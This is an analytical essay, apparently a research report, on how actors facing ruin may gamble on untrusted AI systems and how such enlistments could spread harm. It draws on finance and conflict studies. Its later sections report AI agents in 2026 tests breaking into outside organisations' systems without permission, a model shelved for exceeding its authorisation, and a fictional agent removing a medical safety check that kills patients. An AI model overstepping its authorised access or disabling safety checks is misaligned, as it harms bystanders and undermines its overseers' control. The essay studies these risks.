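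This is strong evidence that companies don't usually gamble, because oil exploration suits gambling so well. A well takes at most a few months to drill, and in 13 per cent of company-years exploration added oil and gas reserves worth ten times what the company had spent on it. A desperate company could plausibly find enough oil or gas to recover before its lenders lost patience. Instead, companies became more cautious, particularly if they had bank loans, debt due soon, or strict loan covenants. None of the bank loans restricted exploration directly, but Gilje thinks the covenants on debts and earnings gave banks indirect influence over how much risk the companies took.

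*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2018) found both kinds of behaviour in the same data. The study used hurricanes, which nobody can predict far ahead and which can push a company toward failure through no fault of its managers. Only about half of significantly exposed firms insure against them. The researchers compared changes in risk at companies that a hurricane hit with changes at companies it missed, then checked whether the difference was larger for distressed companies than for healthy ones, which have almost nothing to gain from risk-shifting. The second comparison should remove other effects of the storm, such as damage to a region's prospects.

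They treated each company as a collection of businesses and judged the risk of each business by the share prices of companies that operated only in that business. They held those risk estimates constant, so a company's estimated risk changed only when its managers expanded or shrank one of its businesses. After a hurricane, moderately distressed companies raised their risk by about 1.2 percentage points, while severely distressed companies didn't raise theirs. The 1.2-point increase was larger than 90% of the changes in the sample.

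The moderately distressed companies did this mainly by closing safer businesses, even ones with good growth prospects, which hurt their lenders. Over the next ten years, these companies were six percentage points more likely to fail than severely distressed companies also hit by hurricanes. Among companies that no hurricane hit, the moderately distressed were ten percentage points less likely to fail than the severely distressed, as one would expect.

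A further comparison suggests that lenders, rather than a lack of money, kept the severely distressed companies from gambling. These companies had broken their loan covenants much more often, which gives lenders a say in how a company is run. Among moderately distressed companies, Aretz and colleagues found that those that had kept their covenants took more risk after a hurricane, while those that had broken them took less.

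A company could also escape its lenders' control if they didn't know it was in trouble. Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2013), in *Can investors restrict managerial investment behavior in distressed firms?*, studied 1,610 listed US companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1983 and 2009. They judged a company's actual distress by how long it had left before filing, and its apparent distress by its Z-score, a common formula that estimates bankruptcy risk from published accounts and the share price. A year before filing, 38 per cent of the companies still didn't look distressed by their Z-scores.

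They then repeated Eisdorfer's test many times, with different samples, measures and controls. For distressed companies as a whole, the result varied and often disappeared. But distressed companies that looked healthy invested more in uncertain times in every version of the test, while those that looked distressed never did. The pattern also held in Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

A good Z-score doesn't prove that managers deliberately hid a problem, since the formula can miss one. The test also doesn't directly show lenders stopping a bet. But it may explain why Eisdorfer and Gilje reached opposite conclusions, because a sample will contain fewer gamblers if lenders notice trouble early than if they notice it late.

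Evidence from a US legal change is also consistent with this. The change required managers of companies near insolvency to consider their creditors' interests, and distressed companies' share prices and earnings became less volatile afterwards (Becker and Strömberg 2012, cited by Aretz and colleagues). Healthy companies' share prices and earnings also became less volatile, which the theory doesn't predict, so something else may have contributed.

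Calder resembles the companies that gambled. It can still pay its bills, it has nine months before the loan falls due, and its bank may not yet know that a third of its clients have left. If the loan agreement required Calder to report any large loss of clients, the bank could intervene while the firm was still worth £6 million.

### What failing banks do

Banks facing ruin should be even more tempted to gamble than other companies. They can raise money quickly by offering savers a higher interest rate, and savers with government-insured deposits have little reason to ask how the bank uses their money. Much of the older evidence that banks gamble comes from the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s.

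Ben-David and colleagues tested the claim on nearly all US banks in two periods that each included a crisis, 1985 to 1994 (about 15,900 banks) and 2005 to 2014 (about 8,100). In their main measure, a bank was distressed if it ranked in the weakest tenth for both capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and distance from default.

Distressed banks mostly pulled back from risk. Over the next year, they raised their capital relative to other banks by more than 0.8 per cent of assets, and their lending grew about 8 percentage points more slowly. They also cut dividends, closed branches and reduced staff. They paid depositors slightly lower interest rates, whereas a bank seeking money for a gamble would have offered higher ones. Their earnings became steadier in both periods.

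Such a study can miss some gambling because a bank that gambles and collapses within the year drops out of the data, leaving the more careful banks behind. Ben-David and colleagues repeated the tests over a single quarter, which gives banks less time to disappear, and still found no increase in risk. Their conclusion is about the average distressed bank, and a minority could have taken more risk.

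The retreat was about equally large in both periods, although regulation differed a great deal. Ben-David and colleagues infer that economic forces beyond formal rules push banks to retreat. For example, depositors may withdraw their money, or managers may fear for their reputations. Shareholders may also want to preserve the bank's franchise value, meaning the profits it can expect if it stays in business. In Varraso's (2025) model, this last motive outweighs the incentive to take risk that deposit insurance creates, so weak banks take less interest-rate risk than strong ones.

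A minority of US banks showed signs of taking the gamble in 2022, when rising interest rates cut the value of US banks' assets by $2.2 trillion. According to a Hoover Institution summary of research by Jiang and colleagues, the banks with the most fragile funding sold or reduced their hedges, contracts that pay out if rates rise, while rates were going up. Selling let them record an immediate profit but exposed them to any further increase. Shareholders would gain if rates fell, while creditors and the government's deposit insurer would bear the loss if rates kept rising. The researchers call this "reminiscent of classic gambling for resurrection", which is weaker than saying the banks meant to gamble.

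Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024) later incorporated this work into *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, a wider study of how banks account for such losses. A bank that says it will hold a bond until it matures can leave a fall in the bond's market price out of its reported capital. According to Chicago Booth's *US Banks' Big Interest Rate Gamble*, federally supervised banks were less likely than state-supervised banks to reclassify bonds as held to maturity, all else being equal.

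Property loans give banks another way to hide losses. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues estimate in *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (2025) that 44 per cent of office loans exceeded the value of the building. A bank can extend such a loan instead of admitting that the borrower can't repay it. Concealing the loss isn't itself a gamble, but it can delay outside intervention, and Pryshchepa and colleagues found signs of gambling only at companies that still looked healthy.

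### Two psychological accounts

All these theories assume that people calculate what a bet is worth to them. Psychologists have given two other accounts of how people behave when things go badly, and the two accounts predict opposite responses.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. Although the gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200, 92 per cent chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Losing 4,000 doesn't feel much worse than losing 3,000, so the chance of losing nothing looks attractive.

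In Jensen and Meckling's argument, owners gamble because lenders will bear the losses. The people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment chose to gamble even though they would have borne the whole loss themselves. If managers behave the same way, even a firm without debts might gamble, and the chance to pass losses to lenders would be only part of the motive. But the experiment's choices were hypothetical, and the effect depends on the reference point. A founder who compares the firm with its best year sees a loss to win back, while one who has accepted that it will close may treat any money saved from it as a gain and avoid risking it.

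Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that threatened people and organisations become rigid. They take in less information, concentrate decisions in fewer hands and fall back on what they have practised most. This can work well against a familiar threat but badly when conditions have changed. A rigid payroll firm would cut costs and call its old clients instead of handing their accounts to an AI agent. The slow declines of Kodak and Blockbuster fit this account better than the view that actors facing ruin gamble.

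Rigidity could explain why distressed banks shrink and why severely distressed companies didn't add risk after hurricanes. It explains less well why the response of moderately distressed companies depended on whether they had broken a loan covenant. Companies that had broken one and companies that hadn't were both under threat, so the difference more likely comes from what their lenders could do. Concentrating decisions in fewer hands could even make it easier for a leader who wants to gamble to do so, because fewer people can object.

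### Which actors are likely to gamble

Hidden trouble and weak outside control are the best-supported predictors that a company facing ruin will gamble. Lenders can intervene only if they can see the trouble and have the power to act on it. Ben-David and colleagues' results suggest that banks often hold back from gambling for other reasons too, so the absence of control doesn't guarantee a gamble.

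An actor also needs enough resources to place a bet. This follows from the arithmetic, but there is less evidence for it. Pryshchepa and colleagues cite a study by Bhagat, Moyen and Suh (2005), in which about 60 per cent of distressed companies with operating losses cut their investment as their financial health declined, while the rest used new capital to increase it. A company that nobody will finance may want to gamble but be unable to, and a cheaper bet would remove that obstacle.

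Personal punishment matters most for political and military leaders, and it can either encourage or discourage a gamble. A leader who will go to prison after any defeat faces no added punishment for risking a bigger one. A company manager whose career would survive an orderly closure, but not a scandal, has good reason to be cautious. Gambling is therefore likely when small and large losses bring the same punishment, and less likely when the punishment grows with the damage. Offering a losing leader a safe retirement reduces the temptation, as the exile figures before 1998 suggest, though it also lets some people escape justice.

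None of this evidence gives a value for g, because the studies mostly estimate how much distressed actors changed their risk on average, not how many of them gambled. About 40 per cent of loss-making companies increased their investment, but that figure doesn't measure g either. Some of those investments were probably sensible, and a company can also gamble without investing more, as the banks that sold their hedges may have done. I think g is probably low for ordinary companies with attentive lenders. It could be much higher for leaders who expect prison or death after any defeat, though there are far fewer of them.

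An average can also hide the gamblers. Suppose 1,000 companies come close to ruin. Nine hundred of them cut their risk by two points on some scale, and the other 100 raise theirs by ten. The average falls by 0.8 points, so a researcher would correctly report that distressed companies become more cautious on average, even though 100 of them gambled.

A g of 0.1 would make the loop weak. In the earlier example of 1,000 ruined actors, lowering g from 0.3 to 0.1 would cut the loop gain from 0.3 to 0.1, so the rounds would die out almost at once. Even if two-fifths of gambles relied on untrusted AI, each enlistment would have to ruin more than 25 others for the loop to grow. But the first round would still include 20 enlistments, down from 60, before any of them had harmed a rival.

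The value of g could also rise during a crisis. If many companies' troubles stay hidden at once, or lenders have too many failing borrowers to watch, some companies that would normally face control will escape it. The model also assumes that an enlistment must bring another actor to ruin before that actor gambles, and the hurricane study suggests that this leaves out some potential gamblers. The companies that took more risk after hurricanes were in moderate trouble, while the worst-off companies held back. An AI agent that weakens its owner's competitors could therefore lead some of them to gamble without bringing any of them close to bankruptcy.

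## Why the gamble might be an untrusted AI

A company facing ruin can gamble in many ways, and most of them don't rely on untrusted AI, so the loop's third link needs its own explanation. The share of gambles that do rely on untrusted AI, u, depends on what AI offers a desperate actor that other bets don't, and on whether the actor can get access to it.

### What AI offers that other bets don't

Calder's loan falls due in nine months. Opening a branch abroad could take longer, while the supplier's agent could start work within days. A company that can't raise the money for other bets may also still be able to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent. The gain has to be large, because trimming office costs by 5 per cent would leave Calder far short of what it owes. An agent that did the work of most of its staff might save the company.

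The buyer can also skip the testing. An untested agent starts work as readily as a tested one, whereas a half-finished oil well produces nothing. The difference between the two agents shows only when something goes wrong.

Some of these attractions may be weaker than they look. In *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025) say that AI raises productivity only after a company has spent heavily on data, skills and reorganisation. A firm with nine months left can't wait for those gains. The researchers also say that companies short of resources often adopt AI superficially and gain little.

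Large companies have been disappointed as well. The consultancy Gartner surveyed 350 companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were using or piloting AI agents or other automation. According to ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI — and they keep regretting it* (2026), 80 per cent of those using such tools had cut staff, but they weren't getting the returns they expected. AI isn't always cheap to start using, and ITPro also reports that some employers lay people off to pay for their first investment in it, hoping it will pay off later.

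Calder's owners need a very large gain, so a poor average return would deter them less than it would a healthy company. If most buyers of AI lose money but a few do extremely well, the bet would appeal to the owners.

### A numerical example

Suppose two actors, one desperate and one healthy, can enlist the same untrusted AI. Each values its own survival at 1. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm. That harm would mean a loss of 2 for the actor that enlisted it and a total loss of 50 for everyone, including that actor.

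| | Desperate actor | Healthy actor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the AI | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of survival with the AI | 40% | 97% |
| Gain from better odds | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Actor's own expected cost from harm | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Net result for the actor | +0.15 | −0.18 |
| Expected cost to everyone together | 5 | 5 |

The desperate actor enlists the AI and the healthy one declines. Enlisting the AI would cause the same expected harm of 5 whichever actor did it, and the desperate actor's gain of 0.35 offsets very little of that harm.

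The healthy actor would refuse even a system that guaranteed its survival, because it has only five percentage points left to gain and the expected cost is 0.20. In general, an actor enlists when

Δ > q × c

where Δ is the increase in its chance of survival, q is the chance of serious harm and c is the actor's own share of the cost. With Δ at 0.35 and c at 2, the desperate actor will accept any risk of harm below 17.5 per cent. If it had to bear the full cost of 50, it would accept only a risk below 0.7 per cent. The healthy actor's limits are 1 per cent and 0.04 per cent, so it too would take some risks that are bad for everyone together. Desperation makes the range of such risks much wider.

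The table probably understates the difference between the desperate and healthy actors. It counts the cost of 2 even when the desperate actor fails anyway. That may fit a leader who faces prison for the harm on top of losing office, but a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose. If the cost falls only on an actor that survives, and survival and harm are independent, the desperate actor's expected cost drops to 0.4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.08 and its net gain rises to 0.27, while the healthy actor's expected cost barely changes.

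Whether the desperate actor picks AI depends on what other bets are available. A currency trade that raised its chance of survival from 5 to 15 per cent, and had no other effect on it, would be worth 0.10, less than the 0.15 it expects from the AI. If the trade raised the chance to 25 per cent, it would be worth 0.20 and the actor would choose it. As AI systems improve, more gamblers would choose AI even if the number of gamblers stayed the same.

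Suppose a trusted system is on sale that is equally capable, equally quick to obtain, and has almost no risk of serious harm. The desperate actor gains 0.35 from it instead of 0.15, so it switches voluntarily, and the expected harm of 5 disappears. On the table's numbers, the actor prefers even a less capable trusted system, as long as it raises the chance of survival above 20 per cent. If only survivors pay for harm, that threshold rises to 32 per cent, because the actor then cares less about safety. The buyer of a trusted system could still take customers from rivals, but would no longer expose everyone else to the risk of a serious accident.

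Lack of time is the main reason a desperate actor might not wait for such a system. Suppose the actor could make the untrusted AI safe by testing it first, but would lose ground during the delay. If the delay cut its chance of survival from 40 to 25 per cent, the tested system would be worth 0.20 to the actor, and it would test. If the delay cut that chance to 15 per cent, the tested system would be worth only 0.10, and the actor would use the AI untested. A healthy actor loses almost nothing by waiting. The test is worth about 5 to everyone together in either case, so it could make sense for someone else to pay for it or for a lender to extend the deadline.

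### States that arm rebels they can't control

People have long given power to agents they had reason to distrust. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, studies one such case, asking why a state would arm a foreign rebel group to fight an enemy instead of sending its own army. In a dataset of 285 rebel groups active since 1945, 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link to a foreign government, and sources alleged one for another 30.

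A state that sponsors rebels saves money and its own soldiers' lives. It can hide its involvement, and the rebels know the country better than an invading army would, but the sponsor gives up some control. It can't be sure beforehand how competent or loyal a group is, a problem economists call adverse selection. Once the rebels have weapons, they may pocket the money, abuse civilians or turn on their sponsor, which Salehyan calls agency slack. A buyer of untrusted AI has both problems, since it doesn't know what the system will do when it gets real power and may not be able to correct it afterwards.

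Jordan hosted and supported Palestinian fighters in the 1960s. They launched unauthorised raids on Israel, which retaliated against Jordan, and they set up checkpoints and collected taxes like a second government. In September 1970, after militants had landed hijacked airliners in the country, Jordan moved to expel them by force. Rwanda later armed Laurent Kabila, whose rebels overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire. Kabila then expelled his Rwandan advisers and armed Rwanda's enemies, as Mobutu had. Decades earlier, Che Guevara had gone to help Kabila launch a rebellion and had come to advise Cuba against supporting him.

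Sponsors try to keep control by choosing groups that share their language or ethnicity, placing advisers in rebel units and threatening to cut off supplies. Some give the rebels enough support to keep fighting but too little to win, so that they stay dependent. An AI user can do something similar by limiting the system's permissions. But a desperate actor can't easily take this precaution, because it needs an agent strong enough to win.

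Part of Salehyan's argument counts against the third link. He proposes that states will use their own forces when their aims are "immediate and dire", because the stakes are too high to risk losing control. He also expects strong states to sponsor rebels more often than weak ones, whose efforts are more likely to backfire. He hadn't tested either proposition. If both hold, most sponsors are fairly secure states trying to hurt a rival using few of their own resources, and a state fighting for its life controls its agents closely or does without them.

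A desperate actor may not have that choice, though. A state can do its own fighting only if its army has some chance of succeeding, and Calder's staff can't save Calder. The rebels in these partnerships often resemble Calder more than their sponsors do. Salehyan expects groups to prefer local support, because foreign money reduces their independence and foreign backers may abandon them. But when their own government threatens them and they can't raise money at home, many accept a foreign backer because they see no other option.

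### Do companies in trouble adopt more AI?

Rech and colleagues found that Chinese companies heading for trouble adopted less AI than others, the opposite of what we might expect if desperate companies tend to choose AI. They studied 33,097 yearly observations of listed companies between 2007 and 2023, excluding finance and software. They counted a company as distressed if the stock market regulator had given it a special warning label, usually after two years of losses, and looked at its AI adoption two years earlier. They measured adoption by counting AI patents and how often terms from a list of 72 appeared in annual reports.

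Healthy companies adopted AI earlier than distressed ones, and more of them adopted it. Distressed companies narrowed the gap late and unevenly, and stayed slightly behind. According to the paper, this may be partly because healthier companies can better afford the investment that AI needs.

One result points the other way. Annual reports include a section in which managers discuss the company's performance. When the researchers trained their prediction models only on 2021 and 2022, frequent AI terms in that section went with a higher predicted risk of distress, even though frequent AI terms in the report as a whole went with a lower one. Managers of a struggling company may talk up AI to reassure investors, which is much cheaper than adopting it. Among the companies already at the highest predicted risk, however, frequent AI terms lowered the prediction whether they were counted in that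 section or in the whole report. The researchers think this could reflect companies retooling in a crisis, which would be close to a desperate firm turning to AI, but this is an interpretation of how a model ranks companies, and nobody checked what those companies had bought. The AI measures also improved the predictions only slightly, helping most of the models identify one to three more of the 51 distressed companies in the 2023 test.

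Wang (2026), in *Can AI Talent Investment Reduce Corporate Risk?*, measured the share of each Chinese listed company's advertised jobs that involved AI from 2016 to 2024. Job advertisements are harder to fake than annual reports. When a company raised that share, it became less likely to receive the regulator's warning label. The link was stronger among smaller and less productive companies, and among those that had trouble raising money.

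This last pattern supports one of the numerical example's assumptions, that AI improves a weak actor's chances more than a strong one's. But a company that can hire AI specialists still has money and time, and the specialists may make its systems safer. Wang also compares two Chinese retail groups. JD built AI into its main business and kept its risks under control, while Suning changed strategy repeatedly, got little from its investment in AI and slid into a crisis that ended with affiliated companies in bankruptcy restructuring. Suning's case shows that a failing company can spend on AI without being saved by it, but leaves open whether the company turned to AI because it was failing.

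Banks show a different pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), presented at a Bank of Finland conference, covers 35 listed Chinese banks from 2013 to 2024. It measures each bank's stability by comparing its capital and profits with the usual swings in its earnings. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI intensity was about 22 per cent less stable a year later. Its earnings had become more volatile and its profits lower, while its capital had hardly changed. The link was stronger at banks with little ready cash or unreliable funding.

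The index averages mentions of AI, cloud computing and big data in annual reports, and the strongest link was with cloud computing. A bank that moves its records to a cloud provider hasn't enlisted an untrusted AI, so the result may partly reflect the disruption that any large technology project causes.

### Which came first

These studies all face the difficulty that several effects could be happening at once. AI could make a company healthier or weaker, a healthy company could buy more AI because it has the money, and a failing company could turn to AI as a last resort. Only the last of these effects belongs to the loop's third link.

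Drăgan and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and used AI intensity in one year to explain stability in the next. But managers often see trouble coming before the accounts show it, and a bank that turned to AI for that reason would also show AI adoption first and instability later. The researchers therefore also predicted each bank's AI intensity from conditions outside the bank, such as how much AI other banks in its province were adopting and how fast the number of local AI firms was growing. The link remained, which makes it less likely that the banks' own troubles explain the result, provided that a local technology boom doesn't also affect bank stability in other ways, such as by encouraging risky loans to new companies.

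If they are right, AI makes banks weaker. That would matter to the loop's first and fourth links, but it would not be evidence that weak banks choose AI. Rech and colleagues cite related work by a different Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that companies with deeply integrated AI took about 6.5 per cent more risk in their investments and financing.

The lower adoption among distressed companies doesn't rule out the third link either. Suppose half of healthy companies use AI, but only a quarter of fragile ones do, because they have less to spend. If fear of ruin then raises the fragile companies' share to 40 per cent, distressed companies are still less likely to use AI than healthy ones, even though distress has pushed them toward it.

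Researchers could test this better by using Aretz and colleagues' hurricane method to check whether companies hit by a sudden shock gave AI systems more access and authority over the following year than similar companies that escaped it. They would also have to record whether anyone had tested those systems for that level of access and authority. Mentions in annual reports, patents and job advertisements can't show this, so none of the existing studies measures u.

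### Where a desperate actor would get the system

Some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Developers of these open-weight models can't switch off copies people have already downloaded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

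How much the delay matters depends on what the actor needs. In a war, a system several months behind the enemy's might be of little use. Calder needs an agent that can run payroll more cheaply than people do, and once an open-weight model can do that, Calder has little reason to care how far ahead the best closed model is. But if its competitors use the better model to cut their prices further, the open-weight model might no longer be enough.

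Developers restrict access to some of their most dangerous features. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full hacking capabilities of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such limits would hinder a political faction that wanted to break into its opponents' computers, but they wouldn't affect Calder, which wants none of the restricted features. The danger in Calder's case comes from the passwords it gives the agent.

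For the same reason, even a closed model from a careful developer becomes untrusted when a customer gives it more power than anyone has tested it for. Laws and contracts can limit what customers do with a model, but untrusted AI is still generally available.

### How developers behave under competition

AI developers face a similar choice when a rival is close behind and their safety work isn't finished. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

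OpenAI was more cautious that September. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The two decisions aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic changed a rule about its future conduct, while OpenAI had a particular model with a known fault. Still, they show that competition can loosen a safety commitment at a company that isn't in danger, and that it doesn't always override safety concerns. Neither company was facing ruin, so neither decision tests the third link. OpenAI's decision fits that of the healthy actor in the example, which has little to gain from the risk. A developer with a few weeks' cash left and a model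 that had failed the same tests would be a much better case.

### Losing sides that have turned to AI

The clearest announcement of this kind came from Path to Rebirth, a very small Japanese party founded in January 2025 by Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor. All 42 of its candidates lost in the Tokyo assembly election that June, and all ten lost in the upper house election in July. Ishimaru quit, and Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student who researches AI, won the contest to succeed him. In September, Okumura announced that the party's new leader would be an AI.

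News reports differ on how far the plan had gone. Lau and Asada write in *AI have a dream?* that the party had "unveiled plans" for a chatbot penguin as leader. But Tokyo Weekender quotes Okumura as saying "We'll develop AI", which implies that the system did not yet exist. TRT World reports that the party hadn't decided when or how to introduce it, and that Okumura would remain leader in name. According to the Jamaica Observer (2025), the AI would decide matters such as how to share party resources among members, but would not dictate their political activities.

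So the reports confirm that the party promised, after heavy defeats, to give an AI some authority. The party had no seats to lose in those elections, so a stunt that attracted attention was a reasonable bet. The planned system would count as untrusted, because nobody can show that a system is safe before building it. But the AI would control only a small party's resources, so a failure would hurt few people outside the party. Okumura's profession may also explain the choice better than the party's defeats.

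Parties and governments that aren't losing have turned to AI as well. TRT World notes that Albania had just appointed an AI "minister" to fight corruption. In Japan, a party called Team Mirai uses an AI interviewer to ask voters about its policies, but it doesn't hand AI the leadership. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* that the party won nearly four million votes and 11 seats in the 2026 lower house election. A losing party may be more willing than a rising one to give AI authority, but two parties are far too few to tell.

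Ukraine is a more serious case. It fears for its survival, and its army has been short of soldiers for much of the war with Russia. In April 2024 the government lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25. Ukrainian forces have also given part of a lethal task to AI by adopting drones whose software can follow a target an operator has picked and steer the last part of the flight by itself.

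The shortage of soldiers is only one reason for doing so. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, so Ukraine would want this software even if it had plenty of pilots. Russia uses similar software, although defeat would not threaten its existence in the same way. It is also unclear whether the software is untrusted in the sense used here. Its power is narrow while a person still chooses the target, and operators can measure over thousands of flights how often it hits the chosen target. Those flights would provide much less evidence about how well a drone would choose its own targets. An army would match the loop's third link more closely if it let drones choose targets because it had run out of soldiers, before anyone had shown that the drones could tell a soldier from a civilian.

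## How an enlisted AI can ruin others

After a desperate actor enlists an AI system, the loop continues only if the enlistment ruins others. The system could succeed and take a rival's customers or territory, or it could fail and harm bystanders. Rivals might drop their own precautions to keep up. A system with its own aims might also gain from disorder or from people's dependence on it, and work to increase both. These possibilities differ in how much they add to D, the average number of actors that one enlistment ruins.

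### When the gamble works

Calder's agent has one chance in five of working. Suppose it works, and Calder takes so many clients from a competitor, Dunmore, that Dunmore can't repay its own bank. Dunmore's owners now have the same reason to gamble that Calder's had, so they buy an agent too. If it works, Dunmore wins the clients back and Calder faces ruin again. If it fails, Dunmore closes and its remaining clients move to Calder, leaving Calder safer than before.

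Between two rivals, the loop continues only as long as the gambles succeed. Suppose every loser gambles on an agent, and each gamble has a chance p of ruining the other firm. The rounds add up as they did for the loop gain, so the expected number of enlistments, including Calder's, is 1 / (1 − p). This is 1.25 when p is 0.2 and 5 when p is 0.8. A more capable agent would cause fewer accidents for the firms' clients but would also prolong the contest.

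The contest ends early if the loser settles. Dunmore's owners might sell the firm to Calder for enough to clear their debts. If half of all losers settle and p is 0.8, one enlistment leads to another only 40 per cent of the time, and the expected number of enlistments drops from 5 to about 1.7.

A contest between two firms can't grow, because each enlistment ruins at most one rival, but a contest in a crowded industry could. An agent that worked one time in five, and ruined ten competitors when it did, would ruin two per enlistment on average. Failed gambles would lower that average slightly, since the failed firm's clients would move to other firms and might save a competitor that was about to close.

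Wars can end in the same two ways, but less decisively. A state can't enlist an AI once it has been destroyed, and has no need to if it trusts a peace treaty. However, a beaten government may carry on from exile, a beaten army may become an insurgency, and the loser's neighbours may conclude that they are next. A treaty also has to survive later shifts in power.

### When the gamble fails

How much an accident adds to D depends on how many outsiders it harms and what share of them can't recover. Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of both numbers. In each one, an AI agent that OpenAI or Anthropic was testing or using internally got into the computers of an organisation that had not agreed to it. Neither company was desperate, so the incidents are evidence about harm to bystanders but not about who gambles.

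The best-known case took place in July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement.

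Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, as it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the organisations four days later, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

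In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending also got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation, but it was angrier that OpenAI had not told it about the hack until September.

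*OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age) reports that OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The company also faces lawsuits, including one in which California's attorney general wants a court to order changes to its practices and impose financial penalties (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state had singled out one company for a problem that other major developers share.

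None of these accounts reports a victim that went out of business or came close. Even if the 100 organisations were a fair sample of likely victims and none of them failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent. They probably aren't a fair sample, because many of the incidents may have been trivial.

Accidents at a desperate firm could also do more damage than these did. OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day to look for further incidents. Spending at that rate would exceed Calder's entire £6 million value within weeks. Calder's owners would also have a strong reason to hide an accident from their bank and clients, so victims might never learn of it. An OpenAI executive agreed that Australia might not have discovered the Medicare breach if the company hadn't reported it.

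Victims also differ in how well they can respond. Hugging Face used AI to piece together more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. A small employer whose payroll had gone missing would probably lack the staff or equipment to do this.

The NotPetya attack of 2017 shows that accidental damage can be extremely expensive and still ruin few of the organisations it hits. NotPetya was ordinary malicious software, not AI, and the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for it. It targeted Ukraine but spread within hours to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug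 maker Merck lost several hundred million, yet both survived, as did the other multinationals that reported the heaviest losses. Maersk's loss was about 1 per cent of a year's revenue, and its customers still needed containers shipped once its computers were restored. Some small Ukrainian businesses may have closed because of the attack without anyone recording the cause.

Besides the Medicare breach, Cyprus Mail lists seven breaches at Australian companies since 2022. All but one of the companies kept trading, including the country's biggest airline, grocer and health insurer. The exception was MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions and went into administration, a form of insolvency, after hackers exposed the data of 12.9 million people. The list covers only well-known cases, so it can't show how often breached companies fail. But it fits the idea that large companies with many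 sources of income survive breaches that can put a specialist firm out of business.

### When rivals drop their precautions

An actor that would probably survive without AI may still enlist it after a rival does. The healthy actor in the earlier numerical example turned down an untrusted AI because it had little to gain. Suppose a competitor enlists the system first, which cuts the healthy actor's chance of survival from 95 to 65 per cent. If the same system would raise that chance to 90 per cent, the gain of 25 points exceeds the actor's expected loss of 20 from enlisting it, so the actor enlists it too.

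A competitor frightened into enlisting an untrusted AI adds nothing to D, which counts only ruined actors, but it adds directly to the loop gain. With the earlier values for the share of ruined actors who gamble (0.3) and the share of gambles that use untrusted AI (0.2), an enlistment has to ruin about 17 actors to produce as many further enlistments as frightening one competitor into enlisting. That competitor may then have accidents of its own, which do add to D.

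The laboratory race game offers a little evidence for this, since players tended to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives a fictional example, in which three American AI companies are about a month apart. Some executives want more time to fix their models, but they lose the argument to colleagues who fear losing revenue and investment. One company's agent then updates the software that dispenses medicine at a group of hospitals. Four patients die because the agent removed a rarely used safety check to make the software faster.

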